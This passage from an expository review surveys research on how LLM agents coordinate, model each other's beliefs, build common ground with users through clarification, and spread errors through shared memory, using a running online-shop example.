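*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured both abilities in newer models on the same tasks. Agents in a simulated house each received private information and could send only a few messages. For example, one agent might place a bowl on a table in a room that a second agent can't enter, and the second must be able to confirm that the bowl is there. It can do this only if the first agent realises that the second needs to be told. After each task, the researchers asked the agents questions such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in. The table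 gives the average success in a single run for four of the seven models.

| Model | Standard tasks: completed | Standard tasks: belief questions | Hard tasks: completed | Hard tasks: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

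The paper's main result shows a larger gap. No model completed any hard task in all three of its runs, while the models answered 45.0% of the belief questions correctly on average. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it requires three successes for tasks but not for questions. The single-run figures don't have this problem, and they still show a large gap on the hard tasks.

On the standard tasks, however, both Gemini models acted correctly more often than they answered correctly. The hard tasks come from a generator given mostly examples that current models had failed, so the low completion rate partly results from how the tasks were made. The gap therefore depends on both the choice of tasks and the models.

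The researchers accepted a task only after checking that agents could complete it when they all had all the private information. Complete sharing was therefore enough for every task, and agents needed theory of mind because they could share so little and had to decide what to say to whom. The check also shows that the failures don't come from an inability to find or move things. In a sample of failures, 93% involved problems such as withholding information, ignoring what a partner could or couldn't do, or messaging the wrong agent.

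### Tests made from recorded failures

Games and simulated houses may not resemble the failures of real agent systems. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, therefore tried to make test questions out of failures that had already happened. They used recorded runs from the MAST collection that its annotators had labelled as misalignment between agents. A run qualified only if it met four conditions:

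1. Another agent had an identifiable role, belief, intention or state of knowledge.
2. The acting agent didn't correctly take this into account.
3. The record showed what a better action would have been.
4. The researchers could write a reasonably clear question and answer about it.

In one qualifying run, an agent working with the music service Spotify needed an access token, a code that proves it has permission, but a supervisor agent kept sending it account passwords. The question based on this run is what the Spotify agent requires and what the supervisor should provide. It covers both the partner's state and the right response to it, though the model only has to describe that response, not carry it out.

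Ishfaq and Melo examined 242 runs for conversion, and 39 (16%) qualified. They had already excluded 258 runs from one framework in which an agent's "partner" was a program that only executed code and had no beliefs to consider. Many of the examined runs that didn't qualify consisted of agents repeating their prompts or getting stuck in loops. These numbers don't measure the share of misalignment failures that theory of mind could prevent, since a failure can involve a false belief without producing a clear question. But they confirm that the label "misalignment" covers many failures with other causes. In a trial on 18 runs, the two researchers agreed on 17 classifications (kappa = 0.92).

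They also tried to train a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the 39 questions. The training settings barely changed the model, and it gave the same answers as the untrained version on 28 new questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether such training works. A positive result would also have been hard to interpret, because the scoring counted overlapping words instead of checking whether an answer was right, and most of the training questions were about programming while the test questions were about general tasks.

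Ishfaq and Melo built ToMAS partly on the studies by Riemer, Juneja and their colleagues, and partly on others that point to separate weaknesses. In one of these others, models scored above 80% on questions about a shared environment but below 40% on questions about what a partner knew. Another found that capable models can cooperate poorly even when they lose nothing by helping, a problem that better modelling of the partner wouldn't necessarily fix.

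### Reasoning from the scene

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents that cannot communicate should often not predict each other. It starts with teams in which every agent runs on the same model, so each agent predicts its partner by simulating a copy of itself. If two agents each conclude that the other will take the red ball, both leave it and may then pick the same alternative.

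Their benchmark, DivvyBench, reduces coordination to choosing targets. Two agents have ten steps to take eight targets, and they choose at the same time without exchanging messages. Some targets require the agents to split up, because neither gets the target if both choose it. Others require them to meet, because they can take the target only if both choose it at once. Mixed tasks contain both kinds.

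Two agents that choose at random from the same probabilities can't reliably split up. With eight targets, they pick the same one at least an eighth of the time, whatever the probabilities. They can take all eight in four steps only if they never pick the same target, and the chance of that is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%. The agents need some difference that leads them to separate targets, but it mustn't keep them apart when they need to meet.

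Theory of Scene is a set of instructions for reasoning about this. Each agent has a public role, such as leader or follower. Before each action, it goes through these steps:

1. It decides whether the roles and the situation already determine who does what.
2. It decides whether each target needs several agents at once, only one agent, or work in a certain order.
3. It works out a division of labour for the whole team and takes the part that belongs to its role.

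For example, both agents might list the remaining balls in the same order. If they have to meet, both choose the first ball. If they have to split up, the leader takes the first and the follower takes the second.

The researchers also used two existing benchmarks. In GovSim, five agents harvest from a shared resource that collapses if they take too much. In Overcooked, two agents share a kitchen. The table shows the percentage of DivvyBench tasks completed, the average percentage of GovSim's 12 rounds that the resource survived, and the number of dishes per Overcooked game.

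| Method | Split up | Meet | Mixed | GovSim | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on the scene without special instructions | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 26.5% | 2.41 |
| Predicting the partner and responding | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 32.2% | 3.09 |
| Hypothetical Minds | 66.0% | 62.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% | 3.13 |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 85.2% | 3.67 |

Prediction helped agents split up but made them worse at meeting. Agents that predicted their partner's choice and then responded were right over 90% of the time when they had to meet, but only about 30% when they had to split up. Seeing the partner's earlier choices didn't improve this. In GovSim, predicting that others would take a lot gave each agent a reason to take its own share first.

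Theory of Scene's instructions give agents a lot of help, since they name the kinds of targets the benchmark was designed to include. To test whether this explained the results, Yuan and colleagues gave the same text to the agents that predict their partners. With it, those agents succeeded more often at splitting up (88.7%) but less often at meeting (68.7%), so the text alone doesn't account for the difference.

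Theory of Scene also depends on the agents' roles. When both agents had identical descriptions and the model's choices contained no randomness, it completed 0.7% of the tasks that required splitting up. Calling the agents "A0" and "A1" raised this to 92.7%, and calling them leader and follower raised it to 100%.

The role labels work much like matched orders in the aisle, where one robot goes and the other waits. The paper's comparison doesn't include Mu and colleagues' adaptive method. Its predicting agents also used the same method as their partners, the kind of pairing that Mu and colleagues found to fail. The results are therefore strong evidence against having identical agents predict each other in the same way, but weaker evidence against prediction in general.

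The average success of agents that predict and respond rose from 71.1% to 83.8% when one of the two ran on another capable model, Gemma 4 26B. Theory of Scene completed every task with this mixed pair of models.

### Larger teams

Predicting partners becomes harder as a team grows, especially when everyone has to make the same choice. If each agent picks the right target 90% of the time, two agents agree on it 81% of the time and five agents only 59%. In DivvyBench, Theory of Scene stayed close to perfect with two to five agents, while every other method got worse on the tasks that required meeting.

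In GovSim, the researchers increased the number of agents from five to 100 without enlarging the resource. With Theory of Scene, the resource lasted as long with 20 agents as with five in two of the three scenarios. With 50 agents, it lasted more than half the game, while the other methods had almost completely failed. With 100, each agent's sustainable share is half a unit, but agents can harvest only whole units, so the resource survives only if half of them take one unit and the rest take nothing.

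The predictions also became unmanageable. With 100 agents, Hypothetical Minds described on average 92 of the 99 other agents in each prediction. It lost nearly half of its decisions because the text grew too long or the software couldn't read it. The simpler method of predicting and responding covered only 26 of the other agents and still lost 37% of its decisions.

Agents that all reason from the scene can still make a serious mistake together. In a GovSim test that ran for up to 120 rounds, half of the Theory of Scene runs in one scenario had ended by round 12. The agents usually divided only the sustainable half of the resource, but a run ended when they divided all of it in one round.

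### Options that stand out

Agents can sometimes coordinate without roles, predictions or special instructions because one option, called a focal point, stands out. For example, when pairs of people can win a prize by naming the same number from 1 to 100, many choose 1, 50 or 100. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 language models on multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Participants either just picked an answer, guessed what someone else would pick, or tried to choose the same answer as someone else.

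The study measures coordination by the probability that two randomly chosen participants give the same answer. If n participants choose among several options and mⱼ of them choose option j, this probability is the sum of mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) over all options, divided by n(n − 1). For example, if ten participants choose among four options, and seven pick one option while three pick another, the probability is (42 + 6) / 90, or 53%. To compare questions with different numbers of options, the researchers multiply the probability by the number of options, which gives 2.1 here. Random choices would give about 1.

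The models agreed with each other more than people did when simply picking an answer. When the models tried to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. On the Nottingham questions, they tended to choose middle options, while people used a wider range of cues, including cultural ones.

Longer reasoning didn't help the models coordinate. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on its list, even though the order was random. Asking the models for the option most salient to people had little effect either. But when Aharon and colleagues asked for the option most culturally relevant to people, the models matched or surpassed human coordination.

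A shared list can therefore help agents coordinate only if they all see it in the same order or know how to put it in order. Yuan and colleagues tested this in DivvyBench by showing the two agents the same targets in different orders. Agents that predicted and responded almost never met. Agents using Theory of Scene still succeeded 92–93% of the time, because they often sorted the targets by name, which gave both the same list. On mixed tasks, though, their success rate fell from 99% to 81–83%.

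### Which method suits which task

When agents see the same facts and the main problem is deciding who does what, clear roles and a common rule for dividing the work are a better choice than modelling each other's beliefs. Agents can use them without knowing how a partner has behaved before, and don't have to reason more as the team grows. If nobody has assigned roles, agents that need to make the same choice may be able to coordinate by picking the option that stands out, provided the same option stands out to all of them. That is more likely with two copies of one model than with a model and a person.

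Estimating a partner's strategy or order makes more sense when the partner is unfamiliar, behaves consistently and will be around for a while. The agent then has time to learn from its mistakes. If both agents adapt, they need some randomness or a fixed role to avoid making the same adjustment at the same time.

An agent can't tell from a role or a salient option what its partner hasn't seen or has misunderstood. Theory of Scene did well when agents had the same facts in a different order, but nobody tested it with agents that had different facts. In the director task, the right candle depends on what the director can see. In EnactToM, agents must work out which of their private facts another agent needs. Agents need to model a partner's beliefs in cases like these, and current models still handle the hardest ones badly.

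The shop's problem with "ship" is one of these cases too, but unlike the agents in DivvyBench, the shop's agents can send messages. The customer-service agent can therefore ask how the warehouse reads the entry instead of predicting it, so it only has to consider that the warehouse might read it differently.

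## How do people and AI agents build and lose common ground?

The customer-service agent could send the warehouse one message asking how it interprets "ship", but it first has to suspect that they interpret the word differently. People often discover such differences without looking for them, because they make small checks throughout ordinary conversation, such as nodding, repeating an address back or asking "which one?". Language models make fewer of these checks, so the people who use them have to do more of the checking.

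### How people repair a misunderstanding

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) describes the moves people use to build or repair common ground. The table shows six of them.

| Move | Example | When someone uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | "I see", or repeating part of the request | They think they have understood |
| Follow-up | "Can you make it longer?" | They have understood and want more |
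| Clarification | "Do you want a story or a plan to write one?" | They aren't sure what the other means |
| Repair | "I meant JavaScript, not Python" | The other has misunderstood them |
| Reformulation | The same request in different words | The reply missed the point |
| Restart | The same request in a new conversation | They have given up on the old one |

A reply of "I see" or "okay" is weak evidence that the listener understood a request. If the listener restates the request in their own words, the speaker has an interpretation to correct.

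Once two people understand each other's description of something, they can use a shorter one the next time. In *Referring as a Collaborative Process* (1986), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs had pairs of people arrange the same 12 abstract figures six times. One person described each figure, and the other, who couldn't see the first person's cards, had to find it. The descriptions averaged about 41 words per figure in the first round and eight in the last. One person first described a figure as someone ice skating with two arms out in front, and ended up calling it "the ice skater". The listener helped to produce the short name by accepting, questioning or amending earlier descriptions.

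Such names are specific to the partners, as *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) points out. Someone who joined in the sixth round might not know which figure "the ice skater" referred to. A shared log can have the same problem if two agents fill it with shorthand that a third has never seen. Keeping the first, long description next to the short name would help.

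AI models don't reliably shorten their descriptions over repeated rounds. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026), pairs of people identified 80% of the items correctly at first and over 90% by the fourth round. Pairs of AI models that handle both images and text started at 90% and then got worse. They used about three times as many words as people in the first round and never reduced that number. They also kept asking for and giving confirmation in later rounds, so frequent checking doesn't by itself show that two agents are building common ground.

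Results for pairs of a person and an AI are more encouraging. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person and an AI worked on puzzles, one as the helper and the other as the worker. AI workers described the pieces less as the trials went on. AI helpers did too when the pair had no shared view of the puzzle, though never as little as human helpers did. Both sides seem to have adapted even though each pair developed only a small joint vocabulary for the pieces. Training may help models form such conventions. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports that models became much better at this after training on natural human conversations, even though the training didn't include the picture game.

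### How often language models check

An early study, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023), compared language models with people using transcripts of English lessons, emotional support and requests for donations. Before each message from the teacher, supporter or persuader, a model received the conversation so far and wrote its own next message. The models' messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain an acknowledgement, a clarification or a follow-up question. GPT-3.5 never asked for clarification in the support and donation conversations.

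Prompting the model to do more of this made it ask more often but improved its timing less. In the support conversations, the share of GPT-3.5's messages with a follow-up question rose from 11% to 42%, well above the human supporters' 28%. But its agreement with the supporters on when to ask was still low, with a kappa of 0.26. Training on people's preferences between answers also reduced grounding acts, perhaps because people who compare single replies prefer one that looks finished.

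The 2025 study analysed logs of real conversations between people and OpenAI's models on two chat services. Users clarified something in 6% of their turns and the models in 2%, which is the basis for the paper's claim that LLMs are three times less likely to clarify. But in conversations where a person played the assistant, the human assistants also clarified in 2% of their turns. The models differed more clearly from the human assistants in how often they gave more than the user had asked for (45% of their turns, compared with 5%) and how often their users had to repair a misunderstanding (18% of turns, compared with 3%). The two sets of conversations involved different tasks, which may explain part of these differences.

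Repairs and repetitions also tended to cluster. In one of the services, users repaired or repeated something in 12% of their first turns. After a turn like that, the chance that they would do so again in the next turn was 30%. Early misunderstandings may cause later ones, but some requests are also harder than others, which would produce the same pattern.

To test newer models, Shaikh and colleagues built a benchmark called RIFTS from 1,740 opening requests in the logs. They trained a small model to predict from a request alone whether the user would later have to repair a misunderstanding, clarify or follow up, and selected the requests with the strongest predictions. An LLM passes if it asks the right kind of question when a request needs one and simply answers when it doesn't. Off-the-shelf models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, passed 23% of the time on average. They passed on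 96% of the requests that needed no question and 2% of those that needed one.

The 2% partly reflects which replies the benchmark counts as good. For example, the benchmark labels "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing clarification. A doctor might ask about a recent fall, but a list of common causes would also be a reasonable answer. The benchmark also gives credit for any clarifying question, whether or not the user's answer would help.

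### Answering before the request is complete

Suppose someone asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight. In later messages, they add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message will calculate three hours. The right answer is five, because eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains only 12.

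Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into pieces like these. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The researchers tested 15 models and ran each instruction ten times. The table shows how Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, scored on the four kinds of task with right or wrong answers.

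| Task | Original instruction | All the pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 97.4% | 95.7% | 68.1% |
| Querying a database | 97.3% | 94.9% | 43.8% |
| Calling software tools | 97.8% | 98.1% | 36.3% |
| Arithmetic problems | 90.2% | 89.3% | 64.3% |

The middle column shows that splitting the instructions lost little information. The models did badly only when the pieces arrived one at a time, even though they had several chances to answer and the conversation ended as soon as they got one right. Scores fell by an average of 39% across all models and tasks.

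The models could still do the tasks, but much less reliably. Scores in their better runs fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. Laban and colleagues found that models filled in missing details with assumptions, answered too early and then relied on their earlier answers. Models that reason at length before answering did no better. Translation was an exception to the decline, because a model can translate each new sentence without revising the ones before it.

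Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the conclusion that the models are unreliable. They attribute the drop in multi-turn performance to a gap between what the user means and what the model takes the user to mean, and report a method that considerably reduces the drop. The two explanations may describe the same problem, because a model that treats a partial request as complete has to guess the rest, and its guesses will vary from run to run.

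One possible remedy is to repeat what the user has said, as a shared record might. Laban and colleagues tried this with two models on the same four kinds of task.

| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per message | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One new piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8% | 65.3% |
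| One piece per message, then all of them repeated at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |

In both the first and last rows, the final message the model received contained everything it needed, but the model scored 14 to 18 points lower in the last row, presumably because its earlier wrong answers were still in its context. A complete and correct record may therefore not be enough for an agent that has already misread the task. Laban and colleagues advise users to have the model collect all the requirements into one instruction, then use that instruction to start a new conversation. An agent could similarly start again from the record instead of continuing its old transcript.

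The simulated user only revealed the next detail, so the experiment doesn't show how well models recover when a person tells them they have misunderstood. The researchers think real conversations would go worse, since real users may never supply all the details. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the drop may be smaller with current ones.

### Performance and the feeling of being understood

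Psychologists who study human teams say that members have "shared mental models" when they have similar ideas about the task, the equipment and each other's roles. To measure this similarity, researchers can ask each member how closely various parts of the job are related and then compare the answers. Mathieu and colleagues did this in *The Influence of Shared Mental Models on Team Process and Performance* (2000) with pairs of students who flew missions in a flight simulator. Pairs with more similar models worked together better and performed better.

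Two people can have similar mental models without knowing it, so shared mental models are closer to interpreting a situation the same way than to having common ground. A language model could fill in the same ratings as people, but tests of literal and functional theory of mind have shown that its answers may not predict its behaviour. Studies of teams that include AI therefore also need to observe behaviour and results.

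A team's results can differ from how the people in it feel. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Shao Zhang and colleagues had people work with an LLM agent in a real-time cooking game. Mutual theory of mind means that the person and the agent each infer what the other believes and intends. The researchers varied whether the agent had a component for making these inferences, and who could send messages. The component made no significant difference to the team's performance, but people understood the agent better with it and felt better understood. Teams in which both sides could send messages did worse, and most participants thought that communicating added to their workload. Messages took time away from cooking, so this result may not apply to slower work.

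A person's ability to take another's perspective may matter more for results. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2025), Riedl and Weidmann used data on 667 people to estimate each person's ability to solve problems alone and with a language model, adjusting for problem difficulty, and found that the two abilities were distinct. People who were better at taking another's perspective did better with the model but not on their own. The quality of the model's replies also varied with how much perspective-taking a person showed at that moment. These findings are correlational, and people who consider what the model doesn't know may simply write clearer requests.

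*Is That Clear?* (2026) argues that users who answer a model's clarifying questions may feel understood and therefore check its answer less, even if the answer still contains errors. For example, a customer who has answered three questions about a delivery might not read the confirmation. Evaluations of an agent's questions should therefore measure whether they improve the outcome, and measure customer satisfaction separately.

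### One context for several conversations

The philosophers Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context*, set out how a conversational agent should handle context if it is to fit in with human practice. Their framework has 11 criteria. Several of them concern common ground directly. An agent should:

- follow how each contribution changes what the parties take for granted, and keep the common ground of different conversations separate;
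- accept a correction without making the user repeat everything else;
- point out misunderstandings and ask the user to resolve them;
- let users ask how it understands the current context;
- remember earlier conversations, within the limits of privacy.

An agent that remembers little loses track of what the parties have settled, but one that remembers a lot may merge separate conversations. Sterken and Kirkpatrick compare this merging to context collapse, a term from research on broadcasting and social media that describes how previously separate audiences become one. For example, the civil rights activist Stokely Carmichael used to speak differently to Black and white audiences. Once radio and television carried his speeches to both, he had to choose one style, and he kept the one he used with Black audiences.

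With an AI agent, the merging happens in the one long string of text that the model reads. In Sterken and Kirkpatrick's example, a user asks a support agent about a software bug and later about a bill, and the agent answers the second question with steps for fixing the bug. In the shop, a customer might ask for a birthday present to be left with the neighbour. An agent that applies that request to every order from the customer could also leave the office's printer paper with a neighbour.

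Summaries, larger context windows and searchable memory all reduce forgetting, but none of them marks where one conversation's assumptions stop applying. Sterken and Kirkpatrick suggest that agents check the context with the user. For instance, if a user asks for an e-mail to the boss that is both formal and casual, the agent could ask which tone matters more. The user could also ask the agent what it thinks the goal is.

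They offer a philosophical argument without experiments, and they overstate some of the limits. For example, they write that a user can't get a model to be sarcastic without circumventing its safeguards, but ordinary chatbots write sarcastically on request. Their criticism of prompts fits the evidence better. They say a prompt has to serve as both a message and a substitute for shared background, so users have to put everything relevant into it in advance. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, the models did well only when users had done this.

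### Explaining what the other person doesn't know

A shared history can also help an agent decide what to say. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot that has helped someone bake a birthday cake. The cake has to stay cool but is too big for the fridge, so the robot puts it on the patio. If the person asks why, "Because it has to stay cool" would be true but useless, because they already know that. They expected the robot to put the cake somewhere else and want to know why it didn't.

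Spillner and colleagues call the points on which a robot and a person differ their "uncommon ground". The robot can't observe the person's beliefs, so it estimates them from past interactions. Each fact or rule behind the robot's decision gains support if the person has stated it, has probably observed it, or didn't object when the robot acted on it before. The robot then explains its decision using the facts or rules with the least support.

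| What the robot relied on | Evidence that the person agrees |
|---|---|
| The cake is for later | The person said so |
| The kitchen is warm | The person has been in the kitchen |
| Food that doesn't fit in the fridge can go elsewhere | The robot did this before, and the person didn't object |
| It is cool on the patio today | None |

The robot therefore answers that it is cool outside today. If the person had been on the patio but didn't know how big the cake was, the same method would select the cake's size as the answer. The person can accept the new fact or correct the robot, for instance by telling it that food doesn't belong outdoors. The robot records the correction and can treat that point as shared in future.

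The paper proposes this method without testing it on users. It suits systems that reason with explicit facts and rules, but a language model's decision may not depend on a short list of reasons that it can rank. The evidence can also mislead, because a person may know a fact even when there is no record that they do, and several facts may have no support at all. Counting silence as agreement is even riskier, since the person may not have noticed what the robot did.

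The shop could use a simple version of the method. Suppose a customer asks why a parcel is late, and the agent can see from the log that she has opened the tracking page but not the notice about the carrier's new collection time. It should start by telling her about the new time.

### A correction and its record

On Monday, a customer writes to the shop: "Please hold my parcel until I'm back on Friday." The customer-service agent thinks she wants the parcel kept in the warehouse until Friday. If it replied "We'll hold it until Friday", the customer would agree, and neither would notice that she meant something else.

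Instead, the agent tells her that it expects the parcel to leave the warehouse on Friday and reach her on Tuesday. She replies that she wants it to arrive on Friday, when she will be home. The agent answers that the parcel will leave on Wednesday and arrive on Friday, and she confirms this. The second restatement matters as much as the first because it shows her how the agent understood her correction. The agent then adds an entry to the shared log.

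| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Customer's words | "Please hold my parcel until I'm back on Friday" |
| Confirmed meaning | Deliver on Friday, not earlier |
| Rejected meaning | Dispatch on Friday |
| Reason | Nobody is home before Friday |
| Confirmed by | The customer, Monday, 10:40 |
| Applies to | This order only |

The entry includes the rejected meaning because the next agent could easily misread the customer's words that way. The last field guards against context collapse, since she may want her next parcel left with a neighbour. An agent can also start from the settled instruction in the entry without reading a conversation that contains the wrong one.

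So far, only the customer and the customer-service agent have this common ground. The warehouse has to read the entry before Wednesday and show that it has understood, for example by replying "booked for Wednesday's collection". If it writes "will hold until Friday", someone has to correct it as well.

### When a question is worth asking

Checking every message like this would be tiresome. Shaikh and colleagues noted in 2023 that an agent that constantly checks its understanding can be irritating, and in 2025 they suggested decision theory as a guide to when an agent should ask. A simple rule is enough to show the trade-off. Let p be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, q the chance that it is still wrong after asking, L the cost of a wrong guess and c the cost of the question, including any delay. The agent should ask if

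(p − q) × L > c

Suppose the agent misreads one delivery request in ten, and asking the customer a question cuts this to one in 50. The question takes 50p worth of the shop's and the customer's time. If a late birthday present costs £20 in refunds and lost goodwill, asking saves 0.08 × £20 = £1.60 on average, so it is worth doing. If late printer paper costs £3, asking saves an average of 24p, which is less than the time is worth.

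Only mistakes that would change the outcome count towards p, so the agent needn't ask what "ship" means if the parcel leaves early anyway. When a mistake is easy to undo, the agent can also state its assumption and carry on, which burdens the customer less than a question would. This is risky if the customer may not read the assumption before the parcel leaves.

The hardest number to estimate is p, because an agent that misreads a message usually gets no sign that it has. Shaikh and colleagues trained a model to predict misunderstandings and follow-ups from a user's request. It scored 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while GPT-4o-mini, given a few examples, scored 0.51. An agent may do better to decide when to ask based on L, which the shop can often estimate, and to check whenever a mistake would be expensive or hard to reverse.

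A shared record can make a question worth asking because one answer can settle many cases. Asking about a single order of printer paper isn't worthwhile at these prices. But if the agent asks the warehouse once what it means by "ship" and the answer applies to the next 50 orders, asking saves about £12.

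## When does a shared layer spread errors or unwanted influence?

When one log entry settles 50 orders, an error in it can spoil all 50. Suppose the warehouse agent reads an outdated notice on the carrier's website and logs "no Saturday deliveries". The customer-service agent repeats this in a customer's order notes, and a third agent repeats it on the shop's delivery page. An agent planning next week's dispatches then finds the statement in three places, apparently from three colleagues. Version numbers don't reveal the error, because every agent has the latest text of the log.

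### Copies that look like evidence

Suppose the planning agent initially thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1:1, and that an agent that checks the carrier's service gets it right 80% of the time. A report of "no Saturday deliveries" is then four times as likely if the claim is true (80%) as if it is false (20%). The planning agent multiplies the odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio. One report raises them to 4:1, a probability of 4/5, or 0.80. Three independent reports would raise them to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64:1, a probability of 64/65, or about 0.98.

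But the second and third agents only copied the first, and would have done so whether or not the claim was true. Their reports have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability that the claim is true is still 0.80. The planning agent puts its chance of being wrong at 1 in 65, when it is actually 1 in 5.

Many agents probably fall between checking and copying. Suppose the second and third agents each check for themselves half the time and copy the rest of the time. Each would repeat the report 90% of the time if it is true (50% + half of 80%) and 60% of the time if it is false (50% + half of 20%), a ratio of 1.5.

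| How the later agents report | Odds after three reports | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| They always check for themselves | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64:1 | 0.98 |
| They check half the time and copy otherwise | 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9:1 | 0.90 |
| They always copy | 4 × 1 × 1 = 4:1 | 0.80 |

Copying can also raise agreement while lowering accuracy. If three agents check for themselves, all three agree only 52% of the time, but the majority is right 90% of the time. If two of them copy the first, all three always agree but are right only 80% of the time. Someone who measured only agreement would wrongly conclude that the log had helped.

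*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes the same process in language models, where an unsupported claim enters other agents' contexts, reappears in what they write and gains credibility through repetition. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model it like an infection. In their model, β is the chance that an agent adopts a false claim from one colleague in one round, and δ is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it. The claim spreads at first if

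βρ > δ

where ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. If n agents all read each other's work, ρ is n − 1. For teams of this kind, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025, and the false claim eventually reached about 98% of the agents. With five agents, βρ would be 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, far above δ. A log that everyone reads connects agents about as densely as possible, so a false entry would probably spread unless agents dropped false claims much more often.

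### Deciding what enters the record

One safeguard is to check what supports a claim before storing it. *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) presents GovMem, which is designed to do this. GovMem groups observations that share a prompt, a tool or an earlier event, and counts each group only once. It also looks for evidence against the claim, then stores the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person for review.

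The researchers tested GovMem on 120 possible entries from their own project, which people had labelled as safe to store or not. A simpler rule that checked only sources and scope accepted 105 entries, 37% of which should not have been stored. GovMem accepted 31, one of them wrongly, but sent 83 to a person for review. An even simpler rule, under which a person reviews every claim whose support isn't independent, had about the same error rate and needed only 59 reviews. On records from outside the project, human reviewers judged none of 133 important candidates safe to store automatically, not even the 11 that had passed an automatic check.

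Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, tested how false claims in shared memory affect later answers, using four models, including Claude Opus 5. Six agents worked for six rounds with a shared memory, and then another copy of the same model answered a question using only that memory. If the memory contained one false entry and nothing contradicted it, the answer repeated it as fact 97–99% of the time. The answering model couldn't have discovered the error from the memory alone, but it also didn't express any doubt about the claim.

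The researchers also compared rules for admitting claims. The table shows how often the answer contained a false claim when the memory's agents received both the original claim and a copy.

| Rule for storing a claim | Word-for-word copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy labelled as an official document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Require two sources, counting near-identical texts as one | 0% | 68% | 75% |
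| Require an official source | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Require two sources, with perfect knowledge of who copied whom | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rule in the last row relies on perfect knowledge, which no real system has, and it still stored a false claim 95% of the time when two independent sources made it. Across the whole experiment, the two-source rule also stored a larger share of the false claims that agents proposed (12–31%) than of the true ones (5–13%), because many true claims had only one source.

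In a further test, Li and colleagues stored every claim but stopped the agents from reading the shared memory. With Claude Opus 5, the number of claims per run fell from 8.3 to 2.2, while the total number of false entries hardly changed (28 with reading, 27 without). Reading the memory had mainly led agents to repeat claims, including false ones, rather than make new errors. The researchers didn't test whether rules that count supporting sources admit more false claims because of this repetition.

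### Governed shared memory

Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, treat copied errors as part of a wider problem of managing shared records. They identify four types of failure:

- Unauthorised leakage: an agent reads something it has no right to see, such as a support agent finding notes meant for the finance department.
- Stale propagation: one agent updates a shipping address while another keeps using the old one.
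- Contradiction persistence: two incompatible customer preferences stay in the record, with nothing to show which one applies.
- Provenance collapse: nobody can trace an entry to its writer, source or date.

Their service, MemClaw, records who wrote each entry, when they wrote it, which entries it came from and who may read it (its scope). A search first finds entries with a similar meaning. The service is then supposed to remove those the reader may not see, replace outdated ones and add each entry's source. Rules also govern how entries pass from one group of agents to another (propagation).

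The researchers tested each part on the live service.

| Control | What they tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether searches return entries outside the reader's scope | They did in 72 of 164 cases |
| Time | Whether a newer entry replaces one it contradicts | It did in all 90 cases where the service had accepted both |
| Provenance | Whether software can trace a chain of four entries back to its start | It could for all 50 chains, with the right writer at every step |
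| Propagation | Whether agents in the writer's group, and only they, find a new entry | 117 of 120 searches inside the group found it, and none of 80 outside did |

New entries usually became searchable in under a second. The first and last rows both involve searches from outside the group but seem to conflict, so the search filter evidently worked better in some conditions than in others.

The researchers also found a more serious gap. The service checked only which customer organisation an agent worked for, so an agent that knew an entry's identification number could open it directly even if the entry belonged to another group. The operator fixed this the next day. In a second test, agents without permission to read other groups' entries failed in all 36 attempts.

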